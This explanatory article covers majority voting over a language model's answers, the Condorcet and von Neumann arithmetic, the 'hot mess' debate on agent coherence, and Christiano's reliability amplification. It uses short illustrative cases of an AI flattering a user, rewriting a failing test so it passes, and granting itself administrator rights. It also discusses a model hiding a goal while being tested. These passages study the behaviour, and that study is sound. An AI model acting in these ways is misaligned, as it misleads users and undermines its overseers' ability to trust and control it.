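# Majority voting over one language model's answers, and how it strengthens misaligned tendencies

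## What it means to take a majority vote over one model's answers

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a continuation of it. The output is partly random, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. To get a more dependable result, people often run the model several times and act on the most common answer. This is called a majority vote, and each run is called a call or a sample.

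Researchers introduced the technique to make models better at arithmetic and other tasks with a right answer. But voting makes a model's most common behavior more frequent, even when that behavior is unwanted. If a model misbehaves in six out of ten answers to a certain prompt, a vote over 101 answers produces an unwanted answer about 98% of the time. If it misbehaves in four out of ten, the vote produces one about 2% of the time.

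### Why the answers differ

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a small early difference can lead to different reasoning in two answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random choice favours more likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so in principle the answers should be identical.

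In practice, some randomness remains even at temperature zero. Horace He explains why in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). A server processes many users' requests together in batches. The batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the result because computers round as they add. This can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. He asked one model for 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

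A model's tendency, or disposition, to behave in a given way in a given situation is the probability that it does so. Its modal behaviour is the behaviour it shows most often in that situation. Both depend on the sampling settings as well as the model, since a lower temperature concentrates the answers even before a vote.

### Self-consistency

The best-known form of the vote comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to reason step by step, sampled many responses, and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. The standard method at the time was to always pick the most likely next token, which yields one line of reasoning and one answer. That answer need not be the model's most common one, because many unlikely lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer.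 With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that response, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1%).

Wang and colleagues described the method as a "self-ensemble" because all the votes come from one model. They expected it to work because correct lines of reasoning, however varied, should agree on the answer more than mistaken ones do, so the most common answer should be the right one. This hypothesis is about mathematics problems and similar tasks. It gives no reason to think that a model's most common way of treating a user, or of handling a password, is the right one.

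Voting is still used, usually as one part of a larger procedure. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave olympiad problems in mathematics and physics to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took a majority vote over a batch of responses and then had the model pick the best solution among those that reached the winning answer. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) compared more elaborate methods with plain voting over 50 samples, which raised the small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 63.3% to 77.7%. Other work tries to improve on the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports that, across three models and 16 responses per question, the vote was correct in 78.4% of cases and at least one response was correct in 87.7%. A method that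 picked perfectly from the same responses would therefore gain about nine points, and in more than half of the cases where the vote is wrong, none of the responses is correct.

Voting also requires answers that software can match. Wang and colleagues restricted the method to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set, but thought it could extend to open text if there were a way to measure whether two answers agree. For programming tasks, Yu and colleagues selected the best candidate instead of voting, because two correct programs can look quite different.

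### Three misaligned tendencies

A misaligned tendency is a tendency to act against what a system's users or developers want from it. Three kinds come up often in AI safety research.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of what is true or useful. For example, a user shows an assistant the budget for a café that would lose money every month and says how excited they are, and the assistant calls the plan strong.

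Reward hacking is scoring well on a test or reward measure without doing what the test was meant to measure. For example, a programmer asks an assistant to fix a bug that makes an automatic check fail, and the assistant instead rewrites the check so that it always passes.

Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep more resources, access or influence than the task requires. For example, an AI office assistant asked to book one meeting room gives its own account permanent administrator rights over everyone's calendar, in case they are useful later.

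A majority vote can select any of these. If a system collects five verdicts on the café and three are flattering, the owner reads a flattering one.

### The arithmetic for two options

Suppose that each call either shows a certain behaviour or does not. Let $p$ be the probability that a single call shows it, and let $n$ be the number of calls, odd so that there can be no tie. If the calls are independent, the probability that the majority shows the behaviour is

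$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ of the $n$ calls show the behaviour, and the sum runs over every $k$ that makes a majority. With three calls and $p = 0.6$, all three show it with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so a majority shows it with probability 0.648.

| Rate in a single call | 3 votes | 5 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes |
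|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.058 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.154 | 0.021 |
| 0.49 | 0.485 | 0.481 | 0.460 | 0.420 |
| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.519 | 0.540 | 0.580 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.846 | 0.979 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

The rows for 0.4 and 0.6 add up to one in every column, as do the other pairs, because each vote has only two possible outcomes. Voting pushes the rate of the most common behaviour towards one and the rest towards zero, which is called sharpening. The effect is weak when the votes are few or the rate is near one half. Five votes raise a rate of 0.6 only to 0.683, and at 0.51 even 101 votes leave the outcome not far from a coin toss. Each extra vote also requires another full run of the model.

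One half is the turning point because adding two votes is more likely to create a majority for the behaviour than to remove one exactly when $p$ is above one half. The new votes can change the result only if the existing margin is a single vote. Going from three votes to five at a rate of 0.6, the behaviour is one vote short with probability 0.288, and both new votes show it with probability 0.36, so they create a majority about 10.4% of the time. The behaviour leads by one vote with probability 0.432, and both new votes go against it with probability 0.16, so they remove the majority about 6.9% of the time. The difference of 3.5 points raises the probability of a majority from 0.648 to 0.683.

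### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published this result in 1785 as a theorem about juries. The modern statement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* assumes that every juror has the same probability of being correct, that this probability is above one half, and that whether one juror is correct is independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the size of the jury and approaches one.

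The theorem also holds in reverse. If each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority becomes increasingly certain to be wrong as the jury grows. *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* (Goodin and Estlund, 2004) calls this the "sting" in the theorem's tail. *Odds Law* (2026) covers both directions for samples from a model. Under its "vote law", the chance that the vote goes against the likelier side is at most $\exp(-2n(p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2)$, whether that side is right or wrong.

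The proof holds whether or not the majority behaviour is good, or even true. "Correct" is only a label for one of the two options, and the proof would still hold if we replaced it with "flatters the café owner". Goodin and Estlund point out that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, then under the theorem's assumptions each voter was right with a probability of about 0.6 or about 0.4, and we can't tell which from the split alone. Similarly, a hundred calls to a model give a fair estimate of how strong a tendency is, but someone has to look at the answers to find out whether it is worth having.

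Critics of the theorem usually attack its assumption of independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never speak to each other still share evidence, language and habits of thought, and that these common causes make them err together. Holding the common causes fixed can restore independence, but some of the fixed circumstances will be misleading, and in those each juror is more likely to be wrong than right.

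Calls to one model seem to be an almost pure case of this. They share the model, its training and the prompt, and differ only in their random draws. So as long as no call is given another's output, independence is a good approximation. But $p$ already includes the effect of everything the calls share. If the wording of a prompt encourages flattery, it does so in every call, and more calls cannot average the effect away. For the same reason, $p$ has to be the rate for that particular prompt rather than an average over many prompts.

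Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the vote on a set of test questions approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct. It approaches this limit exponentially fast, so further samples soon add almost nothing.

### More than two options

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so an answer can win with less than half the votes. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends Condorcet's theorem to this case. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option, the correct option is the most likely to get the most votes, and its chance of doing so approaches one as the number of voters grows. As before, "correct" can stand for whichever option is the most common. List and Goodin also calculated how fast this chance rises.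 The table gives the probability that the leading option wins outright.

| Shares of the options in a single vote | Lead over the runner-up | 11 votes | 51 votes | 101 votes | 301 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.268 | 0.338 | 0.358 | 0.407 |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.692 | 0.834 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.512 | 0.770 | 0.873 | 0.980 |
| 0.35, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.506 | 0.883 | 0.974 | about 1 |

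An option with a share of 0.35 and weak competition does far better here than one with 0.4 and a close rival. What matters is the margin. Dufour and colleagues give the general bound: with $m$ possible answers, $n$ votes and a margin $\gamma$ between the most common answer and the runner-up, the vote returns the most common answer with probability at least

$$1 - (m-1)\,e^{-n\gamma^2/2}.$$

The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the votes. For four options, the bound guarantees 95% reliability from about 820 votes at a margin of 0.1, and from about 3,300 at a margin of 0.05. The bound overstates how many votes are needed (List and Goodin's exact figure for a margin of 0.1 is 98% at 301 votes), but it correctly describes how fast that number grows as the margin shrinks. *Debate or Vote* (2025) has a similar bound for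 votes among several model agents that also depends on the square of the margin. *Best-of-∞* (2025) applies this relationship in a procedure that decides during sampling when to stop, so that questions with a clear favourite need fewer calls.

There is evidence of the reverse effect in real models too. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compares voting with single answers on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each. On 37 questions where OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano was right only about 13% of the time, voting lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. The theorem predicts this, because if the model gives the right answer 13% of the time, it must give at least one of the three wrong ones 29% of the time or more, and voting favours that answer. The questions were chosen for being hard, so the result is weak evidence of how often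 this happens. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) suggests that it can be common, at least for small models, which voting made less accurate on most of the hard science problems.

With many options, the result can also depend on how the software sorts the answers. Suppose 35% of the answers about the café praise the plan, and the other 65% object to it on four different grounds, with shares of 20, 15, 15 and 15%. If each objection counts as a separate answer, these are the shares in the last row of the table, and praise wins a vote of 101 calls about 97% of the time. If the software first sorts the answers into "go ahead" and "do not", praise wins about once in a thousand votes, even though the model and its tendencies are the same. Counting each answer separately could just as easily favour honesty, if the honest answers all agreed and the misbehaviour took many forms.

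Researchers disagree about whether voting makes composite agents safer, more dangerous or neither. In these agents, software connects many model calls, stores memory, assigns tasks and combines the outputs.

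## The view that agents built from many model calls have no coherent goals

Several researchers think that composite agents, which are built from many model calls, have no coherent goal, meaning one aim that explains an agent's choices across different situations. They therefore doubt that these agents fit the common worry that a very capable AI system will pursue one wrong goal across many situations and over a long time. Each call starts afresh from its prompt, two calls with the same prompt can give different answers, and a small change in wording can produce quite different behaviour. If they are right, an agent's mistakes should push toward different outcomes instead of forming a plan, and a vote has no single misaligned aim to strengthen.

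Proponents of this view argue that repeated calls disagree with one another and that behaviour changes with the prompt. Majority voting reduces only the disagreement, because every call in a vote receives the same prompt. How well the view applies to agents that use voting therefore depends on which argument an author relies on.

### Calls without goals of their own

The engineer Eric Drexler set out an early version of this view in 2023. He argued that researchers had long assumed highly capable AI would be an agent with a lasting existence and goals, partly because they modelled it on people. To him, language models seemed to refute this. They learn by predicting the next token of a text, and this training gives them no preference for one state of the world over another. They can imitate an agent that has goals, but the imitation usually lasts only as long as the text that calls for it.

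Drexler proposed using such models in "role architectures", where software gives each call a narrow role with set inputs and a limited range of actions. To plan a hospital's winter staff rota, for example, one call might propose rotas, another might check them against the rules on working hours, and a third might estimate the cost, before a manager chooses. Each task is a separate episode that starts from the same fixed model. Drexler expected the calls to make serious mistakes occasionally, so he wanted the process around them to check proposals and act in small, reversible steps.

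His argument relies on the prompt, where the designer writes a role that the model's behaviour follows. It does not need the calls to disagree, and would work better if every call performed the role in the same way. He also saw the danger that a prompt can just as easily evoke a deceptive or power-seeking character as a helpful one, since the models' training text contains many stories about deceptive or power-seeking AIs. He granted that long-term memory easily breaks the separation between episodes, so he wanted agents to store information in a form that people can inspect.

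The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a related argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They claim that people can read a composite agent's goals, not that it has none. A language agent, in their sense, is a language model plus files that hold the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. Software passes the relevant parts of these files to the model, which writes the next plan. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants are language agents. One of them, Sam Moore, began a day with a goal written in his file, to run in a local election, and spent the day asking the others for votes.

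Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that the underlying model has goals of its own and works them into the plans it writes. They reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs steer an agent, so it has no incentive to answer misleadingly. They add that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change while the agent runs, so a long-term plan would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it. To illustrate how large the gain in safety could be, they start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's probabilities, which imply that if human-level AI arrives, there is about a 10% risk that humans lose control of AI with catastrophic results. Their two calculations lower this to 1.9% and 0.05%.

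The point about what the model is told is out of date, since agents' prompts now usually describe the agent's task and tools. The point about memory is stronger, but it applies to plans, not tendencies. A model that flatters the café owner in most calls doesn't need memory to do it again in the next call, because every call uses the same weights.

### Unstable agents

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, question whether a composite agent is stable enough to have a goal. They argue that to identify an agent, we must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, follow it through a session, recognise it in a later one, and describe it without contradiction. Language models make each of these hard. They keep no record between calls, their output is partly random, and small changes in wording can change it greatly. They also interact with the world only through text, which can lose or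 distort information.

The paper then considers what happens as developers add components to the bare model:

- Putting the earlier conversation into the prompt makes the replies more consistent, but the agent then depends on how someone selects and summarises that history.
- External memory is just more text in the prompt, and the next output can still contradict it. Two agents can also share one model and part of one memory, which makes it unclear how many agents there are.
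- Tools leave useful logs. But the model still decides how to use them, and an instruction that led to one action can lead to another in a different context.
- Planning modules produce a written plan, which a single contradictory token can undo.

Perrier and Bennett conclude that such components reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. They conjecture that eliminating it would make the models much less versatile.

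Perrier and Bennett respond to the objection that people and companies are also inconsistent but still count as agents. They answer that a person persists however anyone describes them, and a company persists through stable legal practices, while a language model agent has no comparable basis for persisting. Another objection is that only performance matters. They partly concede this, saying that how much harm the instability does is largely an empirical question and that in some uses it may do little. They report no experiments and ask other researchers to measure how stable agents are. Their argument relies on both disagreement between a model's answers and the effect of the prompt, but their list of added components (memory, tools, planning and infrastructure) omits voting, which acts directly on the randomness behind that disagreement.

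### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, gave the view its best-known slogan in his essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). He wrote that people who fear a misaligned superintelligence assume it will be "supercoherent", meaning far more consistent in its aims than any person or institution. He countered that humans, seemingly the smartest creatures on the planet, constantly change their goals and undermine themselves. He saw similar inconsistency in language models. When they behave unexpectedly, he wrote, they are almost never pursuing some other clear goal, and what they do depends on small details of the prompt's phrasing, the sampling technique and the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices). He also argued that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a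 system becomes more complex.

To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein asked 14 scientists he knew to list and rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five ranked the entries by intelligence and six by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and he called the result suggestive rather than definitive. People may mistake plans they do not understand for incoherent ones. He also acknowledged that a smarter system could be less coherent and still achieve more, if its abilities grow faster than its coherence falls.

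One of his remarks counts against applying the theory to composite agents. He suggested that organisations might be more coherent than individual people because their internal rules direct many members towards one goal. If so, software that coordinates many model calls might also direct them towards one goal.

| Author | Do repeated calls disagree? | Does behaviour change with the prompt? | Conclusion about goals |
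|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Not part of the argument | Yes, each call plays the role in its prompt | The model has no goals of its own |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Not part of the argument | Yes, the agent acts on goals in its files | The agent has goals that people can read |
| Perrier and Bennett | Yes | Yes | The agent is too unstable to treat as a normal agent |
| Sohl-Dickstein | Yes | Yes | Smarter systems pursue goals less consistently |

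### Splitting error into bias and variance

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated his theory in statistical terms. When a superintelligent AI does not do what people want, he predicted, most of the error will be variance (the part that changes from run to run) and not bias (the part that repeats). In January 2026 he and four colleagues published a test of this idea on real models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran each model at least 30 times per question and calculated what they now call error-incoherence:

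$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}.$$

At zero, the model makes the same mistake every time. At one, all of the error is variance.

Software repair is the simplest example. Each task comes with automatic tests, and a run scores 1 for each test it passes and 0 for each it fails. Suppose a test fails in a share $q$ of the runs. The average score is then $1-q$, which is $q$ below the target of 1, so the squared bias is $q^2$. The variance of the scores is $q(1-q)$. The squared bias and variance add up to $q$, so variance makes up a share $1-q$ of the total.

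| Failures in ten runs | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence | Error-incoherence, logarithmic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 | about 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 | about 1 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.4 | about 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 | about 0.11 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is for a question with two options. Hägele and colleagues use a logarithmic version of the measure for their main multiple-choice results, and *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) works out how it behaves when a model answers with a single letter. If $p_m$ is the share of the most common answer and $p_c$ the share of the correct one, its formulas for variance and bias give an error-incoherence of about

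$$\frac{1-p_m}{1-p_c}.$$

When the most common answer is correct, the two shares are equal and the result is about one, however rarely the model errs. A model that answers a question correctly 99 times in 100 would therefore count as almost entirely incoherent in its errors on that question. This matters most for the open models in the study, because the main results for the commercial models on GPQA come from a format in which the model gives a probability for each option.

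The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA and from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They also repaired real software in the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, with up to 250 messages per task. Other questions were about safety, such as whether the models would accept changes to their own objectives. On one question about being disconnected, which Hägele and colleagues chose as an example because it was among the most variable, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options almost every time.

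Of these tests, only the safety questions and the software tasks give the model the same input all 30 times, as a vote would. For GPQA and MMLU, the team put ten different sets of example questions into the prompt and ran each version three times, so the variance there includes differences caused by the prompt.

### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions, across all the tasks and frontier models they studied. They call this their most robust finding. They also gave the models the safety questions without answer options, converted the answers into numerical vectors and measured how spread out the vectors were. The spread mostly grew with longer reasoning too.

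Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. One commenter on the forum LessWrong thought this made the result trivial, because harder tasks lead to more mistakes, mistakes are variance, and nothing makes consistent misalignment grow with difficulty. But a mistake that the model repeats counts as bias, and in the table above error-incoherence falls as failures become more common. It rises only if the mistakes become more varied. Difficulty could still be the cause if models tend to guess on hard questions and repeat the same misconception on easy ones.

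Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by splitting runs on the same question into those with more reasoning than the median for that question and those with less. On GPQA, the two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning. The software tasks showed a similar pattern for the number of actions.

This removes differences in difficulty between questions, but the questions may still explain the result. A short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long argument could lead to any of them. Answers would then vary more after long reasoning, whichever model produced them. The team also raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So unusually long reasoning predicts varied errors,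 but raising the reasoning budget does not seem to cause them. Combining several answers to the same question also lowered error-incoherence.

### Larger models

The hot mess theory would have its strongest support if more capable models failed in less consistent ways, but the evidence for this is mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long one large Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models had less bias and less variance in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easier questions, where variance fell faster than bias, and rose on the hardest questions, where variance fell more slowly. It also rose on the hardest questions for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models.

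*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 LessWrong post by RobertM, objects that the paper's abstract gives too much weight to the experiments in which error-incoherence rose as models grew. In most of the experiments, he points out, it stayed flat or fell. Gemma 3's fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the fifth, and he thought the rises for Qwen3 looked like noise. He first made the point more strongly, but corrected it after another user, David Johnston, showed that the comparisons between commercial models were mixed. Sonnet 4, for instance, made more consistent errors than the two smaller OpenAI models on some tasks and less consistent errors on others.

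Later measurements support RobertM on this point. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* compared the smallest and largest models in each of several families. The largest model had higher error-incoherence in Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but it scored lower on four other measures of inconsistency in every family. The logarithmic formula may explain part of this difference between the measures. As models improve, the correct answer becomes their most common answer on more questions, and the formula counts all the remaining error on those questions as variance.

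The clearest evidence for the theory comes from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a long, narrow bowl. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The team concluded that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

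RobertM replied that the small networks miss the target because they lack the ability to reach it, so their failure is little evidence about a system that could reach the target but aims at something else. Johnston thought the result was still some evidence that models learn the right target first, but left open how strong it was. The result is also of limited use for judging voting, because the networks always chose the most likely token, so repeated runs from the same starting point would follow the same path. The variance comes from differences between starting points, so a vote over repeated runs could not reduce it.

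### What a high share of variance implies

RobertM's other main objection is that error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would score close to one even though it hardly ever fails, and he sees no reason to think such a model could not pursue a harmful goal. Hägele and colleagues chose a share deliberately because they wanted to study what errors look like, not how often they occur.

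Johnston argued that a very capable system with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue it and would choose that way each time, so its failures should repeat. Varied failures would therefore be evidence against such a system, though he called this evidence extremely weak for much more capable AI. RobertM replied that a system hiding its goal would look friendly and merely error-prone for as long as anyone was testing it. None of the experiments tests for a goal hidden in this way.

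Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that developers will not get a consistent optimiser without considerable effort. They reason that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes step by step, and that only a vanishingly small fraction of possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal. RobertM used a passage from Claude Opus 4.5 to reply that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare among all possible systems, yet training produces them. He added that AI companies are making a considerable effort to build systems that can solve hard problems over long periods.

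### Revisions and newer models

One member of the team replied to RobertM that they agreed with some of his points, that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that they would revise the paper and its blog post. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". The blog post used to call the results "evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for, and now calls them "a piece of evidence". It no longer includes the phrase "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence", and it has a paragraph on limitations, which explains that the method needs tasks with a well-defined right answer and so reveals little about open-ended or hidden goals. The main conclusions are unchanged, and the abstract still reports that larger models are more incoherent in several settings. *The Hot Mess of AI* appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading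 machine learning conference.

The blog post also notes that its models were at the frontier only in the summer of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Nobody appears to have published the same split into bias and variance for current frontier models, but several studies from 2026 show that newer agents still vary from run to run. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) put 739 questions to a company's document-search agent, ten times each. The runs most often began to diverge when the agent planned what to look up. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) treats consistency between runs as separate from success, and cites earlier work in which inconsistent behaviour predicted failure.

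*SaaS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on office work in real business software. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model than the one Hägele and colleagues used, handled the same staff complaint three times with very different results. On a task about expense claims, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. *SaaS-Bench* attributes this variation to the length of the tasks, where each step depends on the ones before. ByteDance's Doubao scored 0.10 on the expense claims all three times, and if that is its usual result, further runs would mostly repeat it. These results show both inconsistent and consistent failure, but three runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

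## The view that voting removes occasional misbehaviour

A majority vote can serve as a safety measure because it nearly removes behaviour that is rare on a given prompt. Engineers have long used voting to build reliable machines from unreliable parts, and some AI safety researchers hope to do the same with models. Drexler's checks between calls serve a similar purpose.

### Triple redundancy

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a dependable machine from components that sometimes fail. One of his answers was to give the same input to three identical machines and pass on whatever output at least two of them produce. Suppose each machine fails with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two machines fail or if all three do, which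 has probability

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3 = 3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3.$$

If each machine fails 1% of the time, the vote fails 0.0298% of the time, or about once in 3,400 uses instead of once in 100. The gain is much smaller for less reliable machines. At a failure rate of 10%, the vote still fails 2.8% of the time.

Von Neumann also considered voting in stages, where the results of one round of votes become the inputs to the next. Three stages reduce a 10% failure rate to 2.8%, then 0.23%, then less than 0.002%. Here too, the rate moves towards zero only if it starts below one half.

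This assumes that the vote counter never fails. Von Neumann showed that if it gives the wrong output at least one time in six, repeated voting makes the result no better than a coin toss. Ordinary software counts votes almost perfectly, so the problem hardly arises when answers are easy to match. It could matter more in an agent where another model call reads the answers and picks the winner.

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, applied the idea to spacecraft and military computers, which nobody could repair while they were running. In one example, a computer has a 37% chance of lasting as long as its users need it. Running three such computers and taking a majority vote lowers the chance to 31%, because each computer is more likely to fail than to last. But if engineers divide the computer into 60 equally reliable modules,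 each module has about a 98% chance of lasting. Tripling every module and voting on its output then gives the whole computer a 95% chance, provided the voting circuits are perfect. MAKER, a system built from model calls, also votes on each small step of a long task.

Lyons and Vanderkulk assumed that modules fail independently, which is reasonable when parts wear out at random but not when all three copies share a design fault. A model that flatters the café owner once in fifty answers is like a machine with a worn part, but one that does so in most answers is more like a machine with a design fault.

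### Reliability amplification

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a version of triple redundancy for AI agents, which he called reliability amplification. He hoped to build capable systems by combining many weaker agents, but the agents' failures add up. If a system relies on ten agents that each go wrong 1% of the time, and any one bad answer spoils the result, the system goes wrong nearly 10% of the time.

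Christiano supposed that each agent a system draws is well-behaved with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise works against its users. To make a single decision, the system draws three agents, lets them talk, and has each propose an action. The agents then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. (He treated a series of decisions as a harder problem.)

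Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1%. All three agents are good about 97% of the time, exactly one is bad about 2.9% of the time, and two or more are bad about 0.03% of the time. The system probably fails when two or more are bad. When exactly one is bad, a random choice would pick the bad proposal a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would still be about 1%. If the two good agents always reject the bad proposal, the rate falls to 0.03%, as it does for three machines. If the bad proposal still wins one time in ten, the rate falls to about 0.3%.

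The good agents have to recognise good proposals, including ones they would not have made. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where an agent picks among all 100 at random. If agents with good answers cannot tell that the other good answers are good, no procedure can bring the failure rate below 1%. Counting identical answers doesn't help, because the bad answer is as common as each good one. Hardware avoids this difficulty because all working modules give the same output.

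The scheme also requires that no agent be much more able than the rest. In Christiano's extreme example, a malicious superintelligence deliberates with two friendly humans and would probably have far more influence than they do. Even if it could not win support for a terrible proposal, it could steer the humans towards one of their own proposals that had a flaw too subtle for them to notice. This matters less for a plain majority vote over one model's answers, because the calls are about equally able and never see each other's arguments.

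The most important condition for voting is that failure is rare on every input. Christiano required a good agent to be good whatever it is asked, so that failure depends on which agent the system draws. One commenter found this puzzling, because failures usually seem to come from particular inputs. The commenter pointed out that if an agent nearly always fails on a certain question, voting makes failure on that question more likely.

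### Inputs that reliably cause failure

Christiano left such inputs to a separate problem, security amplification. He measured a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly. He imagined an agent that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Using more copies of this agent doesn't help, because every copy that reads the phrase will fail.

Christiano suggested breaking the input into small pieces so that no single agent has to read the whole phrase. One agent might see only a single word, while others work with abstract descriptions of how the words fit together. An attacker would then have to get the agents to produce the phrase themselves, which seems harder than typing it. Christiano expected this to help only if the original system was already fairly secure, and later added that the method could not work on its own. Unlike this method,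 a majority vote does not change what each agent sees.

### Thresholds above one half

A designer can set a threshold other than a simple majority, so that the system takes an action only if at least $k$ of $n$ calls approve it and does something safer otherwise. If all five calls must approve, an action that each call approves with probability 0.6 passes with probability $0.6^5$, or about 8%, compared with 68% under a simple majority.

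| Approval rate in a single call | At least 3 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.683 | 0.337 | 0.078 |
| 0.9 | 0.991 | 0.919 | 0.590 |
| 0.99 | over 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.951 |

With many calls, the turning point moves from one half to the share of approvals the designer requires. If two thirds must approve, adding calls makes an action that 60% of calls would approve less likely to pass. A higher threshold can therefore suppress even misbehaviour that most calls would approve, but it also blocks good actions. For example, a good action that 90% of calls would approve fails a unanimous vote of five about 41% of the time.

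*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) defines accuracy as the chance that the vote returns a correct answer, and trust as the chance that an answer is correct if the vote returns one. A strict voting rule can raise trust while lowering accuracy, because it often returns no answer.

The designer also has to know which option is the risky one. Requiring five approvals before an assistant can grant itself administrator rights makes sense, because refusing is a safe default. The same requirement for warning the café owner about the budget would make the assistant more likely to misbehave by staying silent.

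*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tested unanimous rules on 492 database queries, using committees drawn from six strong models. Committees of two or three rejected a substantial share of the incorrect queries and passed most of the correct ones. But these committees combined different models, and several calls to one model may agree on a mistake that another model would catch.

### Checking answers and trying again

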